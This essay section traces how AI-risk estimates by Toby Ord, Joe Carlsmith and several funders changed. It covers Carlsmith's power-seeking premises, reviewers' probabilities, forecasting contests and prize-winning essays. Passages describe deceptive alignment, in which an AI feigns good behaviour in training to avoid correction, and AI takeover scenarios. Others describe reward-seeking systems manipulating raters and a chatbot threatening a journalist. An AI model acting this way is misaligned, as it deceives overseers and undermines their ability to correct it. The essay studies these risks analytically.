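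The leading systems in AGI research were once game-playing agents such as AlphaGo, which learned by trial and error to beat an opponent. By 2024 they were language models, which are not agents unless somebody turns them into agents. Ord said that the accident story of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which he had made the focus of his own book, therefore "doesn't directly apply", and he called this a big deal. He expected people to be able to build powerful agents out of language models. But a lab might first build a safe AGI that was not an agent and use it to help make agents safe, or governments might outlaw advanced agents and keep the benefits of other AI.

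Language models had also been trained on something like a trillion words, many of them about people judging other people's behaviour. The game-playing systems had no information about human values, and it was very unclear how anyone would teach them. The difficulty now was making an AI care about values already described in its training data. Ord also thought systems learning from human writing might level off near human ability, whereas Yudkowsky had expected AI to go straight past it. The bad news was that training these models took so much computing power that the AGI labs, once fairly academic and cautious, had come to depend on large companies that wanted products quickly.

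The next development Ord described was racing between AI companies. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were already competing, but in 2023 the race spread to the world's largest companies. Microsoft tried to take search business from Google with a powerful chatbot, which threatened revenge on a journalist who had written about it. Ord thought the chatbot was only playing the part of someone who wanted revenge, but he still found this alarming. Google responded to Microsoft by merging its two AI labs and pushing the combined lab towards products. Ord worried that these companies understood the dangers less well than the labs did, and would make it harder for a lab to stop if its own systems became too dangerous.

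Governance had improved a great deal in sixteen months. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and ChatGPT's release a month later drew public attention to AI. In 2023 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, warned of existential risk. That same year, President Biden signed an executive order on the safety of the most advanced systems, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety.

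Ord judged the effect of language models mixed, the racing bad and the governance good, and saw "no clear direction for the overall risk". He repeated the book's one-in-ten estimate rather than give a new one, explaining that he had rounded his figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed that much. But in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that AI was where the most changes had happened since 2019.

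None of the three developments is a critique, and Ord credited no sceptic with changing his mind about AI. He praised only Stuart Russell for foresight. Russell, a computer scientist who is himself worried about AI, had predicted that AI systems would learn from the mass of human writing. Yet by 2024 Ord's views were close to those of two critics. Garfinkel had argued that machines can learn human preferences, and Fodor that the argument for a takeover applied mainly to systems that maximise a reward. Ord's evidence was the arrival of language models, which is a better reason than either critic could have offered at the time. The critics may have prepared him to see what language models implied, but he didn't say so.

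Ord had told the conference that climate risk was down. When he posted the talk online later that year, a reader pointed out that climate scientists now expected serious harm at lower temperatures than before, and Ord agreed that "mixed" might be a better description. Another reader cited David Thorstad's criticisms of the assumptions behind Ord's original estimates and asked whether he had reconsidered them. Ord does not appear to have replied to that question.

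### The July 2026 interview

Ord set out his current views at length in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview he recorded on 2 July 2026. His median date for transformative AI is 2038. By this he means systems so capable that they could take over the world if they wanted to, at a time when science and technology are moving twice as fast as before. He gives it about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. His 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, runs from about three years to a hundred or more. (He was quoting it from memory, and at first said two years.)

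Ord's interval is wide because he thinks nobody knows how much further AI must progress to reach AGI. AI systems go from failing a test to mastering it, and then another test turns out to remain. He used to think AGI might be one more benchmark away, and now wonders whether there could be ten. Experts from different fields also still disagree, and he sees no good reason to ignore most of them. He wants forecasts to say when such systems will exist, not when people could build them, so his own dates include the possibility that governments forbid them. He puts at least a 10% chance on deliberate restraint delaying transformative AI until after 2040.

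In nearly three hours, Ord gave no current probability of catastrophe, but he discussed what makes AI more or less dangerous, mostly in connection with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He thinks an explosion in AI capabilities from this process is credible but unlikely. In Yudkowsky's older version, a program rewrites its own code a thousand times overnight and nobody can intervene. In the version AI companies now describe, thousands of people work alongside AI systems that gradually take over more of the research. Ord thinks this looks somewhat safer because people can watch what is happening and correct it. He is also struck that today's systems do much of their reasoning in readable English, which he considers lucky and compares to manna from heaven.

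But he also lists several ways self-improvement could still make things worse. Capabilities could outrun safety research. A model with bad goals could pass them on to the successor it helps build. Society could miss the chance to learn from weaker systems before it faces much stronger ones, and the first lab to get the process working could gain an overwhelming lead.

Ord has signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humanity at every cognitive task. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) explains that he prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because development resumes by default after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society sees a compelling case for lifting it. Ord doubts that people want superintelligence at all, at least for the foreseeable future, and thinks it would be wrong to build it against the wishes of most of the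 world. He also thinks a treaty between the United States and China is more achievable than most people assume.

His argument doesn't depend on a high estimate, so this doesn't show that his own has risen. He points out that even a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction means 80 million deaths in expectation, more than in the Second World War, and that the effort to prevent it falls far short of matching that. The one in a hundred is hypothetical, and he used the same figure in 2020 to argue that a sceptic should still treat AI as a priority.

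### What an unchanged one in ten would imply

Ord's timelines now look much shorter than the ones behind his original figure. In 2020 he used a one-in-two chance of AGI within a century. If the top of his 80% interval is now about a hundred years, he gives transformative AI close to a 90% chance within that time. The definitions differ, but systems that could take over the world do not sound easier to build than systems that outperform people at almost every task. Some of the shift may not be real, because he took the 2020 figure from experts as a starting point and may privately have expected AGI sooner.

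The table shows what follows if the chance of AGI rises and one of the other two numbers stays where it was.

| Chance of AGI within a century | Total risk, if the conditional estimate stays at 20% | Conditional estimate, if the total stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 70% | 14% | 14% |
| 90% | 18% | 11% |

If Ord still thought that AGI had a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe, his total estimate should have risen to about 18%. If his total is still one in ten, his estimate of catastrophe given AGI must have fallen to about 11%, which would halve the odds and be a real move toward the critics' position.

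Ord has not confirmed any part of this inference. He last repeated the one in ten in February 2024, more than two years before he gave the timelines used here. Rounding could also account for everything. To the nearest factor of ten, any figure between about 3% and 32% rounds to one in ten, so 18% would look the same as 10%. He does not always round so coarsely (his 2020 table includes one in thirty and one in fifty), but he gave rounding as a reason for not issuing new numbers.

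His other remarks don't settle the matter. Gradual progress, readable reasoning and models trained on human writing would be reasons to lower the conditional estimate, and racing would be a reason to raise it. Two things that reassured him in 2024 have become less reassuring. Companies now sell agents, and AI looks less likely to level off near human ability, at least in mathematics. In 2026 Ord was impressed by an AI system that disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that human mathematicians had spent some time on.

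Ord's figure may also be unchanged because he has not recalculated it. In 2024 he argued, based on the direction of each change, that no new figure was necessary, but he did not say what he now thought of the one-in-two and one-in-five estimates. If he has never recalculated the total, the unchanged one-in-ten figure is very weak evidence about whether the critics persuaded him.

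## Joe Carlsmith's report and its rise from about 5% to more than 10%

Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, published his estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe along with the component probabilities behind it. About a year later he raised the estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, and he eventually explained why. Toby Ord had published only a single number and left readers to infer whether it had changed. Carlsmith also faced far more organised criticism than Ord did, because Open Philanthropy asked for it.

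### The six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to state the case for worrying about AI precisely enough that people could disagree with particular parts of it. He focused on what he calls APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans and understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. A system could qualify without being able to do most jobs, so the standard is lower than for AGI.

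The argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070. Carlsmith gave each one a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, which lets him multiply the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
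| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the total the most. On the third, Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build an AI that would never seek power in any situation. But safety only requires that it not seek power in the situations it encounters, and he was much less sure that this would be hard. Developers could train strongly against visible power-seeking and limit what the system can do. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many bad systems before release, unless they were good at hiding their intentions.

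On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing control. He expected smaller failures, or "warning shots", to come first and to provoke product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. If the damage reached a trillion dollars anyway, he thought the situation would look dire, but the world might still bring it under control.

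Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%, the figure most people remember. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to.

### Sceptical arguments already in the 5%

Many of the sceptics' arguments were not new to Carlsmith. Ben Garfinkel and Katja Grace had both commented on earlier stages of the work, as had Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are far more worried than either of them. Carlsmith wrote with recent objections in mind, and cites Garfinkel's among them. His argument doesn't need one AI to leap ahead of all the others, or an AI that perfectly maximises anything. (He did not accept that the case for AI risk had drifted much, at least for him. The central worry had always been that powerful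 artificial agents with bad objectives would have reason to disempower people.)

He also shared the concern about selection that Nuño Sempere would publish two years later. The friends and colleagues he talked to most about AI risk were mostly people who already worried about it. The whole story felt to him like one very specific way for the future to go, and he suspected that such visions are generally wrong. He tried to account for both doubts in his probabilities but admitted that this was difficult.

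Writing the report seems to have given Carlsmith several reasons for optimism. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the 2021 forum post that introduced it, asked where his mind had changed most. He answered that he now saw how much useful work AI might do without planning or any understanding of power. He had also thought of the problem as giving an AI goals that it could safely pursue with almost unlimited ability, but now put more weight on the possibility that an AI with imperfect goals and restricted abilities would never meet a situation in which it went wrong. He was also less sure that competition would push companies to neglect safety, because the same abstract argument would apply to drug companies.

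Carlsmith's 5% estimate already partly reflected scepticism, and he held it loosely. When he assigned low and high values to the six premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His best guess varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. His later figure of more than 10% is above that range, so it probably reflects more than a change of mood.

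### What the reviewers thought

Carlsmith (2021) released ten reviews of the report that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and he added two more over the next two years. Most of the reviewers gave a probability for each premise as well as a total. According to the comments on the reviews, Open Philanthropy approached some reviewers because it expected them to disagree, in one direction or the other, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. One commenter pointed out that hardly any reviewers were mainstream machine learning researchers, and was told that getting those researchers' reactions had not been a priority.

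The table shows nine of the twelve, with Carlsmith for comparison. The third column shows the risk each person saw if APS systems become possible by 2070, which is their total before rounding divided by their probability for the first premise.

| Reviewer | Total risk by 2070 | Risk if APS systems become possible | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00003% | Wants a positive argument that such systems would seek power; doubts that people would lose control permanently |
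| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1% | Such systems are further off; training AI not to seek power may be easy |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2% | Rival AI systems and better security would make failures fairly easy to correct |
| David Wallace | 2% | 17% | Such systems are much further off; nobody will be able to build them without understanding their goals |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 6% | If AI systems took power, it might be power that people should have given them |
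| *Joe Carlsmith* | *5%* | *8%* | |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | 14% | The report assumes too much rational calculation about deployment, and too little bias |
| Eli Lifland (added October 2022) | 30% | 46% | Most of the steps are likelier; the report should ask how people reach safety |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | 84% | Such systems may arrive around 2030, and useful warning shots may never come |
| Nate Soares | over 77% | about 90% | Society would respond so badly that even a moderately hard problem would defeat it |

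Thorstad's estimate of one in five million comes from this exercise. He was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would become possible by 2070, putting the probability at 75%. His total is so small mainly because he gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. If he had given each of those premises 40%, as Carlsmith did, and kept his other figures, his total would have been about 0.7%, close to Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's.

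Wallace's total of 2% was lower than Carlsmith's because he gave APS systems only a 10% chance of becoming possible by 2070. If they did become possible, he thought catastrophe about twice as likely as Carlsmith did. His estimates give Carlsmith a reason to lengthen his timelines and also a reason to raise his conditional estimate, and longer timelines would not in themselves reduce the risk once such systems are possible.

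The original ten reviewers gave totals with a median of 2%, and seven were below 5%. The mean was about 16% because Kokotajlo's and Soares's totals were so high. Carlsmith could therefore have cited the group as grounds for either raising or lowering his estimate. Neither average deserves much weight, since Open Philanthropy had picked several of the reviewers for the strength of their disagreement.

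### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Soares disputed individual premises and also objected that survival requires a chain of things to go right. Eli Lifland, a forecaster from Sempere's group Samotsvety, made the same objection the following year. A related problem, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, can arise even if catastrophe does require every step.

The arithmetic is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier premises fully into account, but people tend not to do this. Anyone judging the fifth premise should imagine a world where safe systems were much harder to build, companies released dangerous ones anyway, and the result was a trillion dollars of damage. A society in that position has already shown that it handles the problem badly, but it is easy to judge the premise as if nothing had gone wrong yet. People are also reluctant to give any premise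 a probability near 100%, so each extra premise tends to pull the overall probability down.

Two reviewers at opposite ends of the table provide some evidence for this bias. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly because he distrusted the method. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%. He later wrote in the comments on the reviews that this had surprised him, that he would have guessed "closer to a couple percent", and that he was sympathetic to the idea that having so many steps had biased him downward. (A couple of percent is above the 0.1% to 1% range he gave in 2020, so the 0.4% may overstate how settled his scepticism was.) Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to the idea too, and was thinking about how to deal with the problem.

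There are reasonable arguments for breaking the question into steps. One experienced forecaster, commenting on the draft, said that good forecasters often do this because people overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Someone who hears about a clash between two countries may jump straight to the probability of war, and thinking about each stage in between usually lowers the estimate. Carlsmith added that a single overall guess can hide how many assumptions are behind it. I think it would be best to use both methods and worry when their results disagree, and Garfinkel's surprise is roughly that kind of worry.

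Carlsmith had tried a check of this kind himself. In an appendix he cut the argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. But he had tried to keep all his probabilities consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so the agreement is weak evidence. His total is also very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Raising the second, third, fourth and fifth premises by ten percentage points each gives 10.4%, so a slight bias at each step would be enough to explain the later rise in his estimate to more than 10%.

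### The revision and its explanation

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no reason at the time and did not publish new probabilities for the six premises.

Shorter timelines could not have produced this rise by themselves, unless Carlsmith's new figure includes the extra point or two for catastrophes outside the premises. If he had become certain that APS systems would be possible by 2070, and changed nothing else, his 5% would have risen only to 5% ÷ 65%, or 7.7%. Starting from 7%, which includes the extra points, he could have passed 10% on timelines alone, but only by becoming more than 90% sure of APS systems. Otherwise, his estimate of the risk given APS systems must have risen. If he still gave APS systems 65%, that estimate went from about 8% to more than 15%.

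Carlsmith's explanation in his May 2023 essay confirms that the conditional estimate was the problem. He wrote that he had realised fairly soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low. Together with his 65% estimate for the relevant kind of AI, it implied that he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine if such systems arrived. But when he imagined actually facing a machine that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, or billions of such machines, he expected to be much more than 8% scared.

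One objection is that fear is not evidence. Carlsmith considers the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows they will feel doomed once they are on the plane, and he agrees that they should not raise their estimate of a crash in advance. He thinks his own case is different because his future self will know much more about AI than he does now, but he calls this a judgement call.

His comparison also slightly exaggerates the mistake he was correcting. The 65% was his probability that APS systems would be possible and affordable, not that anybody would build them, and an APS system need not be a superintelligence. If we assume that such systems are possible and affordable, and that there are strong incentives to build them, his original numbers imply a risk of about 10%. Part of the gap between his 8% and the fear he imagined therefore comes from imagining something more extreme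 than the 65% referred to. He could still reasonably have found 10% too low.

Carlsmith's essay describes people who judge a distant danger as a single whole and never ask how worried they would be if the powerful AI were already here. In a footnote to this passage, he thanks Kokotajlo for pointing out some of these dynamics to him years earlier, and directs readers to Kokotajlo's review. He then gives his own 5% as an example of this sort of mistake. So criticism probably did help change his view, but it came from a reviewer who put the risk at 65%.

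Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a similar argument in 2021 in the comments on the draft. He objected that 5% meant 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which he thought was far too confident. He asked what the world would look like if the disaster were coming, and whether it would look any different from this one.

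Carlsmith replied that 5% might be too low or too high, but he didn't think the point had much force without arguments about AI itself. For example, if Bob has been wrong 99 times out of 100, we should doubt his next prediction, even though the world might look the same if he were about to be right. Yet Carlsmith's 2023 explanation has much the same form as Bensinger's objection. In both, a small chance of disaster is restated as high confidence in safety, which then seems hard to believe. Carlsmith doesn't mention Bensinger, so we can't tell whether the exchange influenced him.

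Carlsmith credits none of the sceptical reviewers with changing his estimate. He thanks Grace for extensive discussion of the essay, including the example of the boat and the waterfall, but her long list of weaknesses in the case for AI risk came out after he had revised his estimate.

### The superforecasters

In October 2023 Carlsmith added reviews by 21 superforecasters, people who have predicted accurately in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran the project with money from Open Philanthropy. The superforecasters completed nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers, plus a question about the multiple-stage fallacy. The table compares their median answers, from May 2023, with Carlsmith's original ones.

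| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall** | **5%** | **1%** |

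The superforecasters found the first half of the argument more convincing than Carlsmith did. Their first three probabilities multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%, but their last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They agreed that people would probably have the means and the motive to build dangerous AI, and that making it safe could well be hard. But they were confident that somebody would stop it before it took over, and many of them doubted that a takeover would destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

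The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% total they gave. This isn't a contradiction, because the medians of separate steps don't have to multiply to the median total, but the gap is in the same direction as Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's. The superforecasters also answered a simpler question, giving a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. The later deadline and the different kind of AI may explain much of the difference, but quoting only the 1% makes them sound less worried than they were.

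Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat toward the superforecasters' view, but not heavily. He had read their arguments and mostly found them unpersuasive. He was also unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone, since superforecasters have a less proven record on questions about the distant future. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He compared the disagreement to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and superforecasters argued about extinction and still disagreed afterwards.

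This small shift is the only one toward the sceptics' view that Carlsmith has reported since publishing the 5% estimate. He did not quantify it, and a figure as imprecise as "more than 10%" would not show it.

### What he has said since

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was joining the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". This estimate means at least 10%, so it is consistent with the 2022 figure, but also with 60%. It also has no deadline and may include routes to disaster other than power-seeking AI.

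Carlsmith had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, and he said the work had made him more pessimistic. The plan depends either on the problem being easier than anyone can count on, or on getting weaker AI systems to solve it quickly while people struggle to check their work. He also believed he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic. He planned to accept shares in the company, at least for the time being, which would give him a financial reason to play down the danger.

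In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay written while he was working at Anthropic, Carlsmith discusses a race between two countries in which the risk of extinction is 50% or 60% if one of them rushes ahead, and 10% if neither does. He made up these figures to illustrate a point about incentives. He does not appear to have published a more precise estimate since May 2022.

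### Which explanation fits

Carlsmith's estimate moved away from the sceptics, but there is little sign that they caused the change. He has never said that the weakness of their reviews made him more worried. News about AI capabilities is a more plausible cause, since he allows that new evidence may have justified some of the rise. But he revised the figure six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reason he gives is that his own numbers conflicted, which he could have noticed on the day he published them. The main reason to doubt this explanation is that he wrote it down a year after the revision and two months after the release of GPT-4. By then, he says, the latest models had made the danger feel much more real to him, and he may have remembered his earlier reasoning as tidier than it was.

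The best explanation is that Carlsmith reconsidered his conditional estimate, probably prompted in part by people who thought it too low. This counts as responding to criticism, though not to sceptical criticism.

Imagining a frightening machine changed Carlsmith's estimate more than 21 superforecasters did. A sceptic might call this a double standard, with some justification, especially as the imagined machine went beyond what his 65% covered. But the thought experiment seemed to show him that his own beliefs were inconsistent, so he had to change at least one. The superforecasters' numbers were mostly evidence that other careful people disagreed, which he already knew. To move him much further, they would have needed a convincing argument that people would bring a dangerous AI back under control, and he did not find one in their reviews.

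## Prizes that funders offered for changing their minds

Joe Carlsmith explained his revision a year after he made it, so outsiders have to trust his memory. A funder can provide better evidence by publishing its estimates in advance, inviting objections, and paying for any that change those estimates. The Future Fund tried this in September 2022, but the fund collapsed before judging the entries. Open Philanthropy ran a replacement the following year and paid out all the prize money, but entries could win without changing anyone's estimate.

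### The Future Fund's thresholds

Beckstead estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI were developed by 2070. He offered $500,000 for an argument that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. He also offered prizes for changing his estimates of when AGI would arrive. His colleagues and the fund's donors did not necessarily share his starting estimates.

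| Beckstead's estimate | Threshold | Prize | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe given AGI by 2070: 15% | 7% | $500,000 | Divided by 2.3 |
| Catastrophe given AGI by 2070: 15% | 35% | $500,000 | Multiplied by 3.1 |
| Catastrophe given AGI by 2070: 15% | Below 3% | $1.5 million | Divided by 5.7 |
| Catastrophe given AGI by 2070: 15% | Above 75% | $1.5 million | Multiplied by 17 |
| AGI by 2043: 20% | 10% | $500,000 | Divided by 2.3 |
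| AGI by 2043: 20% | 45% | $500,000 | Multiplied by 3.3 |
| AGI by 2043: 20% | Below 3% | $1.5 million | Divided by 8.1 |
| AGI by 2043: 20% | Above 75% | $1.5 million | Multiplied by 12 |
| AGI by 2100: 60% | 30% | $500,000 | Divided by 3.5 |

To win $500,000 on the question about catastrophe, a sceptic had to move Beckstead by 8 percentage points and a more worried entrant had to move him by 20. The two shifts were closer in size when measured in odds, though the sceptic's was still smaller. The larger prize favoured sceptics much more. It was worth about $600,000 per halving of the odds if his estimate fell below 3%, and about $370,000 per doubling if it rose above 75%.

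These were large changes. If Carlsmith's "more than 10%" meant only a little more, he roughly doubled his odds, and a change of that size would not have moved Beckstead's estimate to either threshold. A tenfold fall in Beckstead's estimate, like the fall in Ben Garfinkel's, would have earned a $1.5 million prize.

Beckstead wanted large changes because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's grants and be easier to recognise. One commenter objected that if two essays together moved Beckstead past a threshold, the first might earn nothing, and that entrants with evidence on both sides had a reason to publish only one side. The commenter suggested paying by the "bit", the amount of evidence that doubles or halves the odds. Another replied that small changes are worth very little to a funder, because a shift a tenth of the way to the threshold affects about a tenth as many decisions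 and improves each by about a tenth as much, making it worth about a hundredth of the full shift.

Other commenters worried that the fund was asking the wrong question. An argument that spending on AI safety achieves little could have completely changed the fund's grants, but it would not have won any of the large prizes because it would not have changed any of the three probabilities.

### Who would judge the judges

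The fund planned to decide the winners itself. Beckstead accepted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. As a check, the forecasting company Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters to review the most popular entries independently. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had not awarded it one, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000, with at most one such award per question.

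This safeguard was sensible but had a weakness. The superforecasters could recommend an entry on the grounds that it had shifted their own estimates, but a sceptical essay can do little to lower estimates that are already low. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report the next year were much less worried than Beckstead.

Beckstead wrote that the reviews of Carlsmith's report had been helpful to varying degrees but would not have won large prizes. The reviewers included Garfinkel and David Thorstad, so two of the main sceptics had apparently not changed his mind enough to meet his thresholds for those prizes.

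A commenter said the funders had stayed confident even though Open Philanthropy had published outside reviews, some of them harsh, of several other reports that Beckstead cited. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, for example, had put the probability of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low." The commenter thought outside experts would be more likely to enter if the fund could point to a criticism that had changed someone's mind there. Others replied that the reviews were kinder than the commenter suggested, and that some reviewers criticized the reports' false precision without offering a different number.

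Several people also thought three months was too short for anyone without an argument ready, and one asked for a judge who was less worried about AI than the typical effective altruist. These doubts were never properly tested, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes would very probably never be paid.

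### Open Philanthropy's replacement

That same month, in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) promised a new competition so that the entrants' work would not go to waste. One entrant replied that they would have been extremely unlikely to write their essay without the prize or some other payment.

Each essay had to address one of two questions from Open Philanthropy. The first was the probability that AGI would exist by January 2043, and the second was the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. An anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy staff from its longtermist and global health teams judged the essays. Before the judges read any entries, their estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and their estimates for catastrophe ranged even more widely.

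The new contest had no thresholds, so six essays would win even if they barely changed anyone's estimate. The judges gave two-thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to how well it clarified the concepts. The six winners would share $225,000, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 submissions. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament, calling the results the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

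### The six winning essays

**Interest rates.** Chow, Halperin and Mazlish won a first prize for *AGI and the EMH*, which argues that interest rates would be much higher if investors expected powerful AI soon. People who expect AI to make them rich have little reason to save, and people who expect it to kill them have even less. Either way, borrowers would have to pay more. The essay uses a standard equation from economics:

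**r = ρ + σg**

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people discount the future (including for their chance of dying), g is the growth rate they expect, and σ is how strongly they want to keep their spending even over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% a year to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. The American 30-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so either AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong.

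*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* replies that investors who expect AI soon would gain little by betting on it, because by the time they win they will be dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. Even if this reply is wrong, the essay it answers is about when AGI will arrive. Expecting either a good or a bad outcome would raise interest rates, so low rates are almost no evidence about how dangerous AGI would be once it arrived.

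Quintin Pope won the other first prize for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards.

Pope argues that human capabilities grew rapidly for a reason that does not apply to AI development. Animals learn a great deal in a lifetime, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Humans began to preserve some of what they learned by passing it on through culture. By Pope's rough figures, a brain updates itself about 1.2 billion times in a twenty-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biology. AI developers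 do not discard billions of steps of learning between small adjustments, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining an event does not stop it from being evidence, and that almost every historical comparison would fail if it counted only when exactly the same mechanism applied to AI. Pope answered that two situations can look alike but have such different causes that one teaches us nothing about the other.

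Pope's explanation of human history could be right and AI could still be unsafe. He thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems start contributing to AI research. He expects safety methods to keep working if that happens, and he bases this on how well they have carried over between recent AI systems. Readers who draw other lessons from those systems can accept everything he says about evolution without becoming less worried.

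Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* won a second prize for attacking an assumption behind many stories of AI takeover. In these stories, an AI with the wrong goals realises that it is in training and behaves well to avoid correction. It pursues its real goals later, when nobody can stop it.

Wheaton argues that an AI needs four things to do this: goals about the outside world, goals that reach beyond the current task, an understanding of what its trainers want, and an awareness that it is in training. The order in which it acquires them matters. Developers begin by training a language model to predict huge amounts of human writing, which teaches it what it means to follow instructions and behave ethically. If it learns this before it has long-term goals of its own, later training can make it pursue the goal it already understands. An AI would be dangerous if it acquired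 a long-term goal first, but Wheaton sees no reason why training on short tasks would produce one.

A worried reader could reply that understanding a goal is different from having it, as in Katja Grace's example of the system that identifies cats only because this keeps it running. Wheaton answers that if the training tasks are varied enough, an AI with the wrong goal will sometimes do worse on them, and training will correct it. This may be true of an AI that is not yet pretending. Another of his premises looks weaker now than in 2023. He assumed that ordinary internet text would teach a model little about its own situation, but the internet now contains a lot of writing about language models and how companies train them.

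In *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks*, a sceptic puts the chance of deceptive alignment at 0.1% to 1%, and an advocate puts it at 40%. Even at the top of the sceptic's range, the advocate's odds are 66 times the sceptic's. The advocate points out that job seekers and politicians often misrepresent their motives to get ahead.

Wheaton's figure is also not an estimate of catastrophe. It leaves out AI systems that seek reward directly by manipulating the people who rate them, which he called a much more plausible source of risk when discussing his work. How far his argument should lower someone's estimate depends on how much of that estimate came from deceptive alignment. A judge who started at 15%, attributed two-thirds of the risk to deceptive alignment, and fully accepted Wheaton's argument would drop to about 5%. If the judge attributed only a third of the risk to it, the new estimate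 would be about 10%. Under the Future Fund's rules, the drop to 5% would have earned the essay $500,000, but the drop to 10% would have missed the threshold.

**Historical comparisons.** *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) won the other second prize for its estimates of how often events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI have ended badly. The comparisons include the arrival of much more intelligent species, other proposed causes of human extinction, past inventions that seemed threatening, and faulty products. The results vary widely. When a much more intelligent species arrived, about 7% of other species died out on average, but the average chance of human extinction from threats such as asteroids and supernovas was about 0.005%.

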